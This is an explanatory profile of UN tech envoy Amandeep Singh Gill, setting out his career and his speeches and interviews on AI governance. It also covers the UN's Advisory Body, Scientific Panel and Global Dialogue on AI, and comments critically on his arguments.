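# Amandeep Singh Gill's speeches and interviews on AI governance

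## Gill's post and the UN bodies he speaks about

Amandeep Singh Gill (born 1968) is an Indian diplomat who has been the United Nations' senior official for digital technology since 2022. He leads the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET). Much of his job is speaking publicly about AI governance, meaning the rules, institutions and forms of cooperation through which governments and others try to steer artificial intelligence. According to a summary in UN ODET's *News and Resources*, he gave a speech in Shanghai in July 2026 calling for cooperation "grounded in science, inclusive policy and capacity-building". "Science" refers to the work of a new UN panel of 40 experts, "inclusive policy" to a yearly meeting open to every member state, and "capacity-building" to helping countries acquire the skills, data, computing power and institutions to use and govern AI.

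### From disarmament to digital technology

Gill earned an engineering degree in electronics and electrical communications from Panjab University in Chandigarh and joined the Indian diplomatic service in 1992. He was posted to Tehran and Colombo, but spent much of his career on arms control. From 2013 to 2016 he headed the Indian foreign ministry's division for disarmament and international security. He then spent two years as ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body in which states negotiate arms control treaties. During those two years he also worked on principles for autonomous weapons.

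His doctorate, from King's College London, was on "nuclear learning in multilateral forums", which is roughly how governments come to think differently about nuclear weapons by dealing with one another over them. In a later book on the Nuclear Security Summits of 2010 to 2016, he considered those meetings as a model for such learning. This research is relevant to his current argument that a scientific panel and a yearly meeting can change how states handle AI, though neither has the power to compel them.

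Gill moved to digital policy in 2018, when UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened a High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation. He was executive director of its secretariat until 2019, according to UN ODET's *Who we are*, and the UN's Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC, 2025) also describes him as co-lead. The report he delivered for the panel helped define the functions of a UN envoy on technology, the post he later held. He then ran a research project on digital health and AI in Geneva. Guterres appointed the first envoy in 2021, and Gill took over in 2022. Since 1 January 2025 his title has been Under-Secretary-General and Special Envoy for Digital and Emerging Technologies.

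### What the envoy can and cannot do

UN officials explained the new office to the UN Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions, a group of experts that reviews UN spending plans. The committee recorded their answers in *Revised estimates resulting from General Assembly resolution 79/1* (2024). The office advises UN leaders on trends in technology and acts as the UN's advocate and contact point on digital cooperation. It brings governments, companies and civil society together for policy talks and coordinates the digital work of other UN bodies. It supports the follow-up to the Global Digital Compact, the non-binding agreement on digital cooperation that member states adopted in September 2024. UN ODET lists the same five tasks today.

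Gill has no regulatory power. He cannot fine a company, inspect an AI model or bind a state. Nor can he give orders to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, or to UNESCO, the agency for education, science and culture. Both have their own mandates, and the officials told the committee that ODET would do "horizontal facilitation and not hierarchical oversight". The post does offer access, since Gill reports to the Secretary-General and the officials presented his office as a "first port of call" for small delegations that cannot follow a dozen UN agencies at once.

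At the end of November 2024, the envoy's office had eleven positions, of which two were vacant and three were for junior officers on secondment schemes. It had received about $5.3 million in voluntary contributions since January 2021, mostly from the European Union and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. Guterres proposed creating ten posts and moving six existing ones, including Gill's, onto the UN's regular budget. The committee supported the move but advised against the new posts. It also wanted a full map of the UN's existing coordination groups so that the new office would not duplicate them. UN ODET's *A new UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies* (2025) records that the General Assembly decided on 24 December 2024 to create the office.

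Gill's mandate makes him an advocate, so his speeches mix the UN's positions with his own thinking. When he praises a UN body or asks states to carry out the Global Digital Compact, he is stating the organisation's position, and another official in the job would probably say much the same. His own thinking is easier to see in his reasons, his historical comparisons and the objections he chooses to answer.

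### The Advisory Body and its findings

The first of the UN steps that Gill defends was the High-level Advisory Body on AI, which Guterres convened on 26 October 2023 for twelve months. Its 39 members came from 33 countries and were chosen from over 2,000 nominations, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. The members, including Gill, served in a personal capacity. In their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), they claimed only a majority consensus, which meant that no member had to endorse every point.

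The members found a "global governance deficit" and divided it into gaps of representation, coordination and implementation. To measure representation, they took seven AI initiatives from outside the UN and counted which countries had formally joined each:

- the AI principles of the OECD, a club of mostly rich economies (2019)
- the AI principles of the G20 (2019)
- the group drafting the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024)
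- a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- a statement by G7 ministers (2023)
- the declarations of the AI summits at Bletchley (2023) and Seoul (2024)

Seven countries were party to all of them: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Another 118 were party to none: 48 of the 54 states in the UN's African group, 44 of 54 in Asia and the Pacific, 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, and one of 23 in Eastern Europe. All 29 states in the group of Western European and other states were party to at least one.

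The seven countries with full marks are the G7, and no other country could have joined them because one of the initiatives was a G7 statement. The members also left out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI and two General Assembly resolutions of 2024, all of which had very wide support, and they gave a country no credit for what the European Union or the African Union had signed on its behalf. Signing a declaration is also a weak measure of influence. The figure of 118 is more reliable than the figure of seven, since most UN members, nearly all of them in the Global South (the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific), had no formal part in any of these agreements.

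On coordination, the members warned that separate initiatives could split the world into incompatible regimes. They included the UN in this problem, because many of its entities touch on AI but none covers it comprehensively. On implementation, they objected that compliance often depends on goodwill and said that commitments need to produce results. The objection also applies to what the UN has set up since, because none of it is binding.

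Their remedies included an international scientific panel, a policy dialogue twice a year, an exchange for technical standards, a network for capacity development, a global fund for AI, and a small AI office close to the Secretary-General.

### From the Compact to the first Global Dialogue

Governments took up part of this list. On 22 September 2024 the General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact as an annex to a broader declaration, the Pact for the Future. In the Compact, member states decided to establish a scientific panel and start a dialogue on AI governance. They also asked Guterres to propose a coordinating office, a request the United Nations tracks as *Follow-up and review action 10*. This led to ODET, which covers digital technology in general, not just AI. On financing for AI capacity building, states asked only for a report on the options. Guterres has since called for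 a global fund, as UN ODET notes.

Agreeing on the details took almost another year. On 26 August 2025 the Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which sets the *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. No vote was held, which suggests no government objected strongly enough to force one. The Assembly limited both bodies to the non-military domain, so neither covers the weapons questions Gill had worked on in Geneva.

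The Scientific Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, none may work for the UN, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. They must submit one report a year to the Assembly. It must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", meaning the experts may assess the evidence on AI's risks, opportunities and effects but may not tell governments what to do.

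States agreed to less than the Advisory Body had proposed on several points. It had wanted the Scientific Panel to produce quarterly digests, and extra reports whenever new risks emerged. The Assembly asked for the yearly report, thematic briefs if the experts think them necessary, and updates to the Assembly up to twice a year. The Advisory Body had also wanted two policy dialogues a year, partly so that governments could tell one another about serious AI incidents. The Assembly chose a single annual meeting of up to two days. Its list of topics includes safe and trustworthy systems, human rights, capacity gaps and open-source models, but not incidents. UN staff must support both bodies with existing resources and any voluntary contributions from donors.

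More than 2,600 people applied for the Scientific Panel. The ITU, UNESCO and Gill's office, ODET, reviewed them. Guterres called the review independent in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, although ODET answers to him. He proposed 40 people on 4 February 2026, and the General Assembly appointed them for a term from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029. The list in IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* includes two nominees each from Germany and the United States, and others from Iran, Israel, Pakistan and Russia. The panel has 19 women and 21 men.

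At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, the members elected Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa of the Philippines as co-chairs. The resolution requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. Bengio is a computer scientist who won the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in his field. Ressa, a journalist who co-founded the news site Rappler, shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize. The United Nations' *Panel Members* describes their colleagues as a mix of technical AI experts, people from applied AI and safety, and specialists in policy and ethics.

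According to UN ODET, the Scientific Panel issued a Preliminary Report in time for the first Global Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The Assembly had scheduled the Dialogue back to back with the AI for Good Global Summit, the AI conference that the ITU convenes there. The Dialogue is multistakeholder, meaning that companies, researchers, technical bodies and civil society take part as well as governments. Participants do not negotiate, and the formal product is a summary written by the two co-chairs.

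The second Global Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, has a larger task than the first. Its co-chairs must consult governments and try to agree "common understandings" on priorities for international AI governance. EconoTimes' *South Korean Envoy Named Co-Chair of 2027 U.N. AI Governance Dialogue* (2026) names them as Jihoon Cha of South Korea and Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis, their countries' ambassadors to the UN. The results will inform a review of the Global Digital Compact in the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. States may also decide at that review whether the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue continue.

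### The change of Secretary-General

Guterres, who convened the Advisory Body and appointed Gill, leaves office on 31 December 2026 and had no successor as of early December. A candidate needs nine votes in the 15-member Security Council and no veto from its five permanent members, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026). In the tenth informal ballot, on 30 November, Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, who heads the UN's trade and development body, won eleven votes, but two permanent members opposed her. Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates won eight, and one permanent member opposed her. ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) reports that some diplomats think an under-secretary-general could run the organisation as caretaker in January.

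ODET, the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue are based on General Assembly decisions, so they do not end when Guterres leaves office. Gill's position is less secure, because secretaries-general choose their senior officials and the next one can keep or replace him. The UN does not appear to have announced anything about his future.

Whoever holds the post will have a difficult job. In September 2026 President Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected international regulation of AI (AFP, *Trump rejects international regulation of AI*, 2026). Two months later Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026). Guterres will have left office long before that deadline, and Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues regard the choice of his successor as critical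 (*A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, 2026). They write for the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group that wants stronger AI rules.

### The record of what Gill has said

The record of Gill's remarks is uneven. Full texts, such as the Shanghai remarks that ODET published, are the most reliable part, though even these may be the script and not exactly what he said. In edited interviews he answers questions he did not set, but an editor has usually shortened and tidied the answers. Many panels and podcasts exist as recordings with machine-made transcripts, which include nearly everything but can get names and technical terms wrong and do not always show who is speaking.

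News reports often mix Gill's words with a reporter's. Global Issues' *AI ‘moving at the speed of light’ warns Guterres* (February 2026) raised the doubt that such a varied panel could reach consensus. It paraphrases Gill's reply that scientists from around the world had managed to work together even during the Cold War, then quotes him crediting the UN with providing mechanisms through which "scientific understanding, common understanding can be advanced". The argument is presumably his, but the wording of the paraphrased part can't be relied on.

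AI-written summaries of UN meetings are even weaker sources. Citizen Portal's *UN scientific AI panel names Maria Ressa and Yoshua Bengio as co‑chairs* (2026) attributes a briefing to "Steph, a UN staff member" and places it on a Wednesday, but the summary is dated 3 March 2026, a Tuesday. Citizen Portal warns that AI makes mistakes and refers readers to the video.

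## Interviews with the press and think tanks, 2023 to 2026

In February 2023, eight months after his appointment, Gill spoke for an hour and a half with Wendell Wallach and Anja Kaspersen, who were interviewing him for the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs, a New York non-profit. Wallach, an ethicist, had long called for international governance of AI but doubted that the UN could provide it. Kaspersen had been the UN's director of disarmament affairs in Geneva while Gill was an ambassador there. Both were friends of his, though Wallach pressed him hard. Carnegie Council's *Technology Governance and the Role of Multilateralism, with Amandeep Singh Gill* (2023) is a full transcript.

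### Why the UN is slow

Wallach began by asking why the UN's progress on technology was so slow and frustrating. Gill replied that all states have an equal say at the UN, so governments look for consensus, and they begin with very different levels of knowledge. The differences are greatest for a technology that a few countries are developing quickly and the rest have hardly discussed. A small group of like-minded countries could move faster, but it would leave the others behind. Gill called this "a tradeoff that we must embrace". He also thought that UN forums could save time by preparing thoroughly, bringing in companies and researchers, and using the flexibility in their rules of procedure.

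This explains only some of the delay. Other delays come from the UN's own weaknesses and don't make it more inclusive. When Wallach raised these weaknesses, Gill agreed that the UN's structure reflects the world of 1945 and that the Security Council no longer matches the distribution of power. He asked how many data scientists the UN employs, and whether its agencies compete for funding and work on similar ideas without collaborating.

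### Principles before treaties

Gill's main proposal for keeping up with AI is to agree on principles first. "You get what you can and then you build on top of that," he told Wallach. A treaty takes a long time to negotiate while the technology keeps changing, and the consensus that governments finally reach may be too weak to have much effect. Soft norms, which are principles and commitments that are not legally binding, can influence developers and officials sooner.

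His example was lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. He had chaired the expert group on these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty of 1980. The 125 states in the convention could not agree on regulations, but in 2018 they did agree on ten guiding principles, and they added an eleventh a year later. Kaspersen described the main ones:

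- International humanitarian law, the law on conduct in war, applies fully to these weapons throughout their life cycle.
- A responsible chain of human command and control must remain in place.
- States should protect the weapons against hacking, false data and acquisition by terrorist groups.
- States should assess the risks and take steps to reduce them.
- Nobody should attribute human features to the machines.

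Gill drew attention to the principle on humanitarian law. He argued that it gives governments a fixed standard for judging whether the technology is going in the right direction, because it does not depend on how any particular weapon works. He thought the approach had spread, and cited UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics as another example.

Wallach asked whether governments and companies took the principles seriously or had more or less forgotten them. Gill cited a review he had joined at the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional body, a couple of years after the principles were adopted. The review found that militaries were referring to them. "At least they are being referenced, downloaded, and looked at," he said. He admitted that the only check on their use is weapons reviews, the legal assessments some states make of new weapons.

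That is weak evidence, since a military can cite a principle without changing what it does, and in a weapons review the state that wants the weapon conducts the review. As a remedy, Gill proposed a regular forum where states compare how they apply the principles. He warned that people would tire of principles that nobody puts into practice. Governments did not agree until November 2026 to build on these principles by starting to develop international rules for autonomous weapons, and they left open whether the rules will be binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

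Wallach also asked about bad faith. Americans, Chinese and Russians had all affirmed humanitarian law in the talks, yet he saw Russia committing war crimes in Ukraine. If a major power only claims to respect the law, he said, the problem may be intractable. Gill replied that military matters were no longer his responsibility, and that professional militaries everywhere have an interest in upholding that law. He did not address Wallach's concern about a government that breaks the law when it suits its interests, though his point may well be true of officers and their legal advisers.

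### Wallach's doubts about the UN as the venue

Wallach objected more broadly that negotiation between states may be the wrong place to make policy on emerging technology. He said that the companies involved are often more powerful than all but a few states, and that few states understand what the companies are building. He wondered whether people who want AI governance should set up something outside the UN, or in partnership with it.

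Gill conceded part of this. A government at the UN is supposed to represent everyone in its country, including companies, but the negotiators are diplomats from foreign ministries, who may lack the time or inclination to consult the ministries that deal with technology and finance. He agreed that digital companies concentrate wealth and power to an unusual degree. He thought governments had noticed and were coordinating better with business, and he wanted more multistakeholder consultation to close the remaining gap.

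He then gave three reasons for staying with the UN. First, it is the only forum where every country is represented, and it has a Charter and specialised bodies developed over decades. Second, it has common standards in human rights law and the Sustainable Development Goals, the 17 aims governments have set for 2030. Third, through the Global Digital Compact, then still to be negotiated, it could bring the issue to national leaders and reach the next billion people to come online in Africa, southern Asia and Latin America.

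These are good reasons for involving the UN, but they concern participation and shared values and don't address Wallach's worry about power. A company can attend every consultation, endorse the Charter and still release whatever product it likes unless a government with authority over it intervenes. Few governments have that authority over the largest AI developers, and the most important of them, the United States, has since rejected international regulation. Gill also did not address the idea of an outside body working in partnership with the UN, which might have kept some of the UN's reach while avoiding its procedures.

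### Inclusiveness, legitimacy and authority

Seven months later, Gill gave the Associated Press a shorter version of his case. In *The UN's tech policy chief is optimistic about AI*, Peltz (2023) asked him what the UN could bring to AI that other groups could not. Two of the three assets he named were inclusiveness, because the UN brings in many more countries than the existing initiatives, and legitimacy, which he based on its record of helping countries manage biological, chemical, nuclear and space technology. He stressed that this work had promoted peaceful uses as well as preventing misuse.

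The third was authority, and he added a mechanism he had not spelled out to Wallach. Countries can link their AI commitments to human rights treaties they have already signed. Governments then have a treaty obligation to prevent AI systems from excluding communities or violating people's rights, even if the AI commitment itself is voluntary. Gill said this creates "a kind of compliance pressure" that goes beyond moral authority.

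This is probably his best answer to the complaint that soft norms have no force, since it connects them to existing law. But the treaties bind states, so a company faces pressure only if its government acts. They also bind only the states that have ratified them. China has not ratified the covenant on civil and political rights, and the United States has not ratified the one on economic, social and cultural rights. Relying on these treaties also works better for discrimination or surveillance, where the rights are well defined, than for a risk such as losing control of an advanced system.

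Gill told Peltz he worried that people would let AI delude them about what it can do, and that AI would concentrate technological and economic power in a few hands. The people in charge might be very well-intentioned, he said, but democracy needs diversity, competition and openness.

The worry about delusion was old. Kaspersen had said that her and Gill's favourite rule was the one against attributing human features to weapons. Gill had also told Wallach that Indian philosophy had taught him not to be deluded by what is not real. In both cases the danger was seeing more in a machine than is there. AI has advanced so much since 2023 that underestimating it now seems at least as serious a mistake.

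Even so, he described himself as "overall very optimistic about AI" because it could speed up progress in health, agriculture, food security, education and the shift to clean energy. When Peltz asked whether governments could manage AI at all, he said "Definitely". He said they should prevent harm and promote a varied field of innovators so that economic power is less concentrated.

### Keeping up with the technology

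The problem of speed came up again in July 2024, when Tharin Pillay of TIME told Gill that AI develops much faster than the rules for it. Gill agreed and offered three responses, which TIME condensed in *Amandeep Singh Gill* (2024).

Gill first proposed a mix of soft and hard norms, since binding rules are difficult to negotiate at present. He was more cautious than in 2023, warning that "if these commitments are only voluntary, then the accountability gap increases". He also wanted "software reboots", regular updates to governments' understanding of AI, which a scientific panel could provide. Finally, he wanted to bring developers and regulators together so that they recognise problems in the same way. Company representatives might not admit a problem aloud, for fear that governments would "pick up the regulatory pen", but they might go home and fix it.

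That last suggestion is realistic about how companies behave, and such informal contact can work quickly. But it depends on companies making changes without announcing them, so outsiders couldn't know whether anyone had acted. This would widen the accountability gap he had just described.

Pillay also asked how the Global South could benefit. Gill put participation in governance first, so that poorer countries don't just receive what others have decided is good for them. He then listed data, talent and computing power, and pointed to Bhashini, an Indian project that lets farmers use AI in their own languages. He said a chili farmer and an avocado farmer have different problems and need models tuned on local languages and data.

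### The nuclear comparison

TIME also asked about Gill's earlier remark that there was only "a narrow window of opportunity to avoid a Cold War on AI". He replied that the United States under Eisenhower and the Soviet Union under Bulganin had missed an opportunity to prevent an arms race at disarmament talks in London in the mid-1950s. Governments took precautions, almost as emergency measures, after the Cuban Missile Crisis brought the world close to nuclear war in 1962. He asked why countries should not be "more thoughtful about this today" and form habits of working together before a crisis. He accepted that they would keep competing over AI, but wanted some cooperation to balance the competition.

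He had some evidence that the opportunity existed. In 2024 the General Assembly had adopted two resolutions on AI by consensus, one proposed by the United States and one by China. Each country supported the other's text.

The comparison is harder to reconcile with Gill's views on arms control. In the same interview he said that after decades of working with treaties and confidence-building measures, he found that this toolkit "falls short" for the new technologies. He had given some of the reasons to the Carnegie Council. AI is used in many sectors, both civilian and military. An algorithm that keeps learning will change after a regulator has approved it, and it is unclear when the regulator should check it again. Companies and armed forces keep their data and algorithms confidential. No international body oversees military AI the way a drug regulator oversees medicines. Kaspersen raised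 the related problem of verification. Negotiators usually decide what to limit and then how to check it, but she thought that with AI they can only agree on things they already know how to verify.

The two positions are consistent if the lesson of the 1950s is only that rivals should talk before a crisis, even if they cannot use the old instruments. But the London talks are then an odd example, because they were traditional disarmament negotiations over force levels, nuclear weapons and inspection. The opportunity Gill regrets was for the type of agreement that he thinks may not work for AI. Both sides also had nuclear weapons by then, so the race had already begun, and he did not explain why he believes a deal was within reach. Governments controlled all of those weapons, whereas he told TIME that diplomats face a wider gap in knowledge when the private sector is in the lead.

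A better precedent is the permissive action link, which Gill had mentioned to the Carnegie Council. It is a coded lock that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, and by his account one side deliberately leaked the technology to the other because it made everyone safer. This required no treaty or inspectors. Developers and governments could share safety methods and accounts of failures in the same way, which is close to what he wanted from his regular forum. Such sharing would help mainly with accidents, which both sides want to prevent, and much less with a race in which each wants to be ahead.

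### Fragmentation and national differences

By 2025 the Compact was in place and Gill was talking more about fragmentation, the splitting of AI governance into separate national and regional efforts. The Tribune's *UN tech envoy Amandeep Singh Gill calls for inclusive, unified global AI* reports that he called for a globally coordinated approach at a technology summit in New Delhi that April. He explained his view at greater length in *5 Questions for…Amandeep Singh Gill*, an interview for BMZ Digital, the German development ministry's digital platform. The interview is undated but probably dates from spring 2025. It uses the title Gill has held since January 2025, and the interviewer says DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman warned of a "coming wave" of AI a year and a half earlier. Suleyman published his book of that name in September 2023.

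The interviewer asked whether AI needs its own rules or a new approach to digital technology as a whole. Gill did not choose between the two, but called for a global approach "rather than fragmented, nation-specific strategies" and echoed the Advisory Body's findings on gaps in representation, coordination and implementation. He mentioned disputes over whether binding regulation is necessary or "nudges" are enough, over access and safety, and over present and future harms, but took no side in them. His answers read like prepared text, so they are probably a better guide to the UN's position than to his own opinions.

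He ended by asking for room for "diverse regulatory approaches" that respect social and cultural differences. This seems to contradict his complaint about national strategies, but an earlier answer to Peltz suggests how he would reconcile the two. Asked what it would mean to bring the world's discussions on AI together, he spoke of common understandings of the risks, of which governance tools work, and of the agile, distributed model that AI governance needs. Countries could share all of these and still pass different laws. He has not said in these interviews how much those laws can differ before the arrangement stops working. If one country requires safety tests before a model's release and its neighbour does not, a developer can still choose the neighbour, even if both countries agree on the risks.

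Political conditions had worsened by the time Cheney (2026) interviewed Gill for *UN tech envoy talks AI governance and the private sector*, published by Devex, an international development news site, on 24 February 2026. This was a week after India's AI Impact Summit and shortly after the General Assembly appointed the Scientific Panel. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against the appointments, but the American vote matters because Gill's 2024 argument relied on the United States and China supporting each other's resolutions.

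Gill told Cheney that AI governance had moved towards "a member state-owned approach", and he hoped that many more countries would each lead on some part of it. In Cheney's paraphrase, he admitted that the many parallel forums meant fragmentation and said that no single model of governance can fit everyone. He saw some value in the crowded calendar because the new panel and the Indian summit gave developing countries a way to take part. He said these countries felt they had missed three industrial revolutions and did not want to miss this one.

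He also argued that governance can be "an accelerator of opportunities" as well as a way to limit risk. He meant that scientific work can show where AI would do the most good soonest and give early warning of problems such as job losses. This argument is useful for governments that fear rules will hold back their economies, but it mostly describes research and planning, and does not address cases where a safety rule does slow a product down.

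One of Gill's goals for 2026 was to learn how companies apply AI governance from day to day, because "sometimes the national legislation is missing". The goal is sensible because companies know things about their systems that officials don't. His remark also supports part of what Wallach had said three years earlier, since where there is no law, companies' own practices are the only governance.

### Risk and responsibility in the Moscow interview

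In October 2026 Gill was in Moscow for the Global Digital Forum, and Lusine Balasyan interviewed him for Kommersant's *Я не думаю, что ИИ способен уничтожить человечество сам по себе* (2026), or "I do not think that AI is capable of destroying humanity by itself". The newspaper published his answers in Russian, so if he spoke English, his exact words are lost.

Balasyan asked Gill which risks of poorly regulated AI were the most serious for the next five to ten years. Gill preferred to ask which people and institutions are most vulnerable. He said arguments about timing can become as pointless as counting the angels on the head of a pin. He considered growing inequality between and within countries the greatest risk. He also named the loss of languages and cultures, threats to human rights and human control, and disruption to jobs in the short and medium term.

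Asking who is vulnerable keeps attention on harms that are already happening, and it suits an organisation whose members are mostly poorer countries. But Gill had agreed with TIME that the speed of AI is one of the biggest problems in governing it, so timing matters too. A government cannot decide how soon it needs safety tests or help for displaced workers without estimating when the danger will arrive.

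He was more willing to discuss weapons than he had been with Wallach. Kommersant's *Замгенсека ООН призвал к ответственности при применении ИИ в военной сфере* (2026), a short item from the same interview, quotes him on the Martens clause. Under this 1899 rule, named after a Russian diplomat, the principles of humanity and the demands of public conscience apply even where no treaty does. Gill said that nuclear, biological and chemical technologies had all raised strong humanitarian concerns and taboos.

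This nuclear comparison is more modest than the one he gave TIME, and it better suits his case for soft norms because a taboo can restrain governments without a treaty. But treaties have backed the taboos he mentioned for decades, and the ban on chemical weapons also has inspectors. Gill also told Kommersant that commanders must answer for what they do in war and companies for unsafe products. Commanders already do so under humanitarian law, but no comparable international law covers AI companies, so their liability depends on each country's courts and legislation.

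## Remarks at the AI for Good summit, the Internet Governance Forum and the WSIS meetings

At the UN's own technology meetings, people have asked Gill whether his office and the Global Digital Compact duplicate work that other UN forums have done for twenty years, and whether governments are gaining influence at everyone else's expense. Most of them already accept that the UN has a role in governing AI, whereas journalists and think tanks have mostly asked him whether it can govern AI at all.

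The older forums come from the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), which met in Geneva in 2003 and in Tunis in 2005. It produced a yearly WSIS Forum in Geneva and eleven "action lines", which are areas of work led by UN agencies, such as e-learning and cybersecurity. It also led to the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), the UN's annual meeting on internet policy, which makes no binding decisions. Companies, engineers and campaigners take part in these meetings more freely than in most UN negotiations, and some fear losing that access.

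### Two town halls with the IGF in 2022

Gill met the IGF's Multistakeholder Advisory Group, which plans the forum's programme, in an online town hall chaired by Paul Mitchell. IGF's *Town Hall Meeting with the UN Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology (Raw Transcript)* is undated, but the meeting probably took place in the first half of October 2022. Gill said he had been in the post for about three months, and one participant was calling from an ITU conference in Bucharest that ended on 14 October.

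Gill began by explaining why the UN needed a technology envoy. Microsoft has staff who can deal with many UN bodies, he said, but most organisations need a single contact. He also wanted the UN's digital teams to get more money and political attention, and compared them to nuclear security specialists, who had worked unnoticed until President Obama's Nuclear Security Summits brought them resources and made agencies coordinate. The comparison somewhat overstates his office's authority, because the presidents and prime ministers at those summits could order their own agencies to cooperate, which Gill cannot do.

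He asked how to align AI with human values and how to reconcile different countries' approaches to governing it. Governments often start from their own political and economic systems. He suggested starting from shared values and turning those into principles, then practice. But he thought there were "plenty of principles already", worded differently by the G7, the G20 and the BRICS group of emerging economies. He hoped the Compact would be short and practical.

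Mitchell asked how to resist pressure to break up the internet, such as pressure for alternative systems for managing domain names. Gill blamed geopolitics, governments that want their own technology champions, and different attitudes to privacy. He didn't think anyone could remove these causes, so supporters of the multistakeholder approach would have to work harder to preserve it. Tulio Andrade, a Brazilian diplomat and former climate negotiator, argued that negotiation between governments and multistakeholder work are complementary, and that the real danger is countries acting alone. Gill agreed but said everyone would have to change their habits, since companies think about shareholders and academics about publications. He thought governments might have the most to change.

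Bruna Martins dos Santos then said that a few participants worried that the Compact, due in 2024, and the twenty-year review of WSIS, due in 2025, would be "a little bit redundant". Gill replied that member states had decided to hold both and that he saw no contradiction. He knew that some people in civil society valued the WSIS process for advantages they could not normally get elsewhere, and he agreed that these must not be lost.

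Giacomo Mazzone, who represented the media, pointed out that the Council of Europe, UNESCO and the World Trade Organization were already working on parts of the same agenda. Gill compared the Compact to the UN's migration compact of 2018. If governments tried to negotiate a new refugee convention today, he said, "you will lose what you have". A compact can update norms without reopening a treaty and include people who have no seat in treaty talks. He added that the Council of Europe's work on AI covered only part of the world. His warning about renegotiating treaties makes sense for refugees, who have treaty rights to lose, but it applies less well to AI, because there was no global AI treaty to put at risk. His points about participation and geography are more relevant.

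Later that autumn, before the IGF's late-November meeting in Addis Ababa, Gill held a second town hall in Geneva for the wider IGF community. The captions in IGF's *Secretary General's Envoy on Technology Townhall* do not label him, but participants call him Ambassador Gill, and he mentions his past work on autonomous weapons.

Gill described the digital world as a commons, like the seas or outer space. Nobody owns a commons and sometimes nobody looks after it, so users need rules to prevent misuse and keep it open to all. Anriette Esterhuysen of the Association for Progressive Communications, a former chair of the advisory group, liked the idea but thought it would be difficult in practice because the internet is public infrastructure that many sectors own and run. Gill said the Compact could set out principles for governing it as a commons, and gave the example of pooling data for pandemics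 and disasters. He admitted this was still rather abstract. The difficulty Esterhuysen described is greater for AI, since private companies own most of the leading models and the computers that run them.

Canada's representative asked how the Compact would relate to the WSIS review. Gill said that member states would decide, but he wanted the two processes aligned, without repetitive discussions. Roz KennyBirch, a British government adviser, asked how Gill's office would avoid duplicating other UN work. He replied that the Compact process was unique, so "there is no risk of duplication".

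He supported this with examples of how the UN divides its work. The ITU has a strong mandate in technical standards, digital inclusion, capacity building and cybersecurity, while UNESCO deals with ethics. The UN's communications department leads on misinformation, with his office in support, and the head of disarmament leads on autonomous weapons. He said his own office was too small to go far beyond its mandate. His account of who does what inside the UN is reasonable, but a unique document can still cause the duplication people feared by leading to extra meetings and reports on topics that other forums already cover.

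Chris Buckridge of RIPE NCC, which allocates internet addresses in Europe and the Middle East, was concerned about the UN's commitment to the multistakeholder approach and asked Gill how healthy it was. Gill had "no hesitation" in calling it very strong. He said Guterres had told the General Assembly that the Compact would come out of a multistakeholder process or not at all. But he conceded that nobody had really worked out how to get from consultation to implementation.

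Adam Peake of ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, thought people in the room might have the answer. In 2003 he had sat in a corridor for five days while governments decided whether to let outsiders into the preparations for WSIS. By the end of the process, non-governmental groups could speak and add documents to the official record. He thought the UN had since taken some steps back. Gill called the WSIS arrangement a good example, but said that some governments think it goes too far and others not far enough, and as an official who serves all of them, he could not promise Peake the same access again.

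Another participant asked whether the big technology companies were involved. Gill said they were, but that he wanted them to put "some skin in the game", by which he meant contributing money and effort, and treating the talks as more than public relations or a way to manage regulation. He also wanted to hear from smaller companies and from companies outside Silicon Valley.

### AI standards and the ITU

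Gill attends the ITU's AI for Good Global Summit as a guest. In May 2024 he joined its governance day by video from Singapore, where the High-level Advisory Body on AI was meeting. ITU's *AI Governance Day* paraphrases his remarks in only one sentence, saying he described the UN's Summit of the Future that September as a chance to put AI governance into the Compact.

The record is much fuller for July 2025, when AI for Good and a high-level WSIS meeting took place in the same week at the Palexpo centre in Geneva. Together they drew over 11,000 participants from 169 countries, according to ITU (2025). On 11 July Gill joined a panel to launch a database of more than 700 AI standards and technical reports. Standards are agreed specifications, such as how to test a system or make products work together. The ITU built the database in response to a request in the Compact, working with several partners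 and two other international standards bodies, ISO and IEC.

In the transcript included in Digital Watch's *High-level AI Standards panel* (2025), Bilel Jamoussi of the ITU asked how standards bodies could give governments, industry and the public more clarity. Gill said that the usual process for developing standards is "not fit for purpose for what AI needs" because it is too slow. He wanted the bodies to work more closely together, meet regularly to compare how standards work in practice, and reduce overlap. He also wanted them to consider the social effects of AI as well as the engineering.

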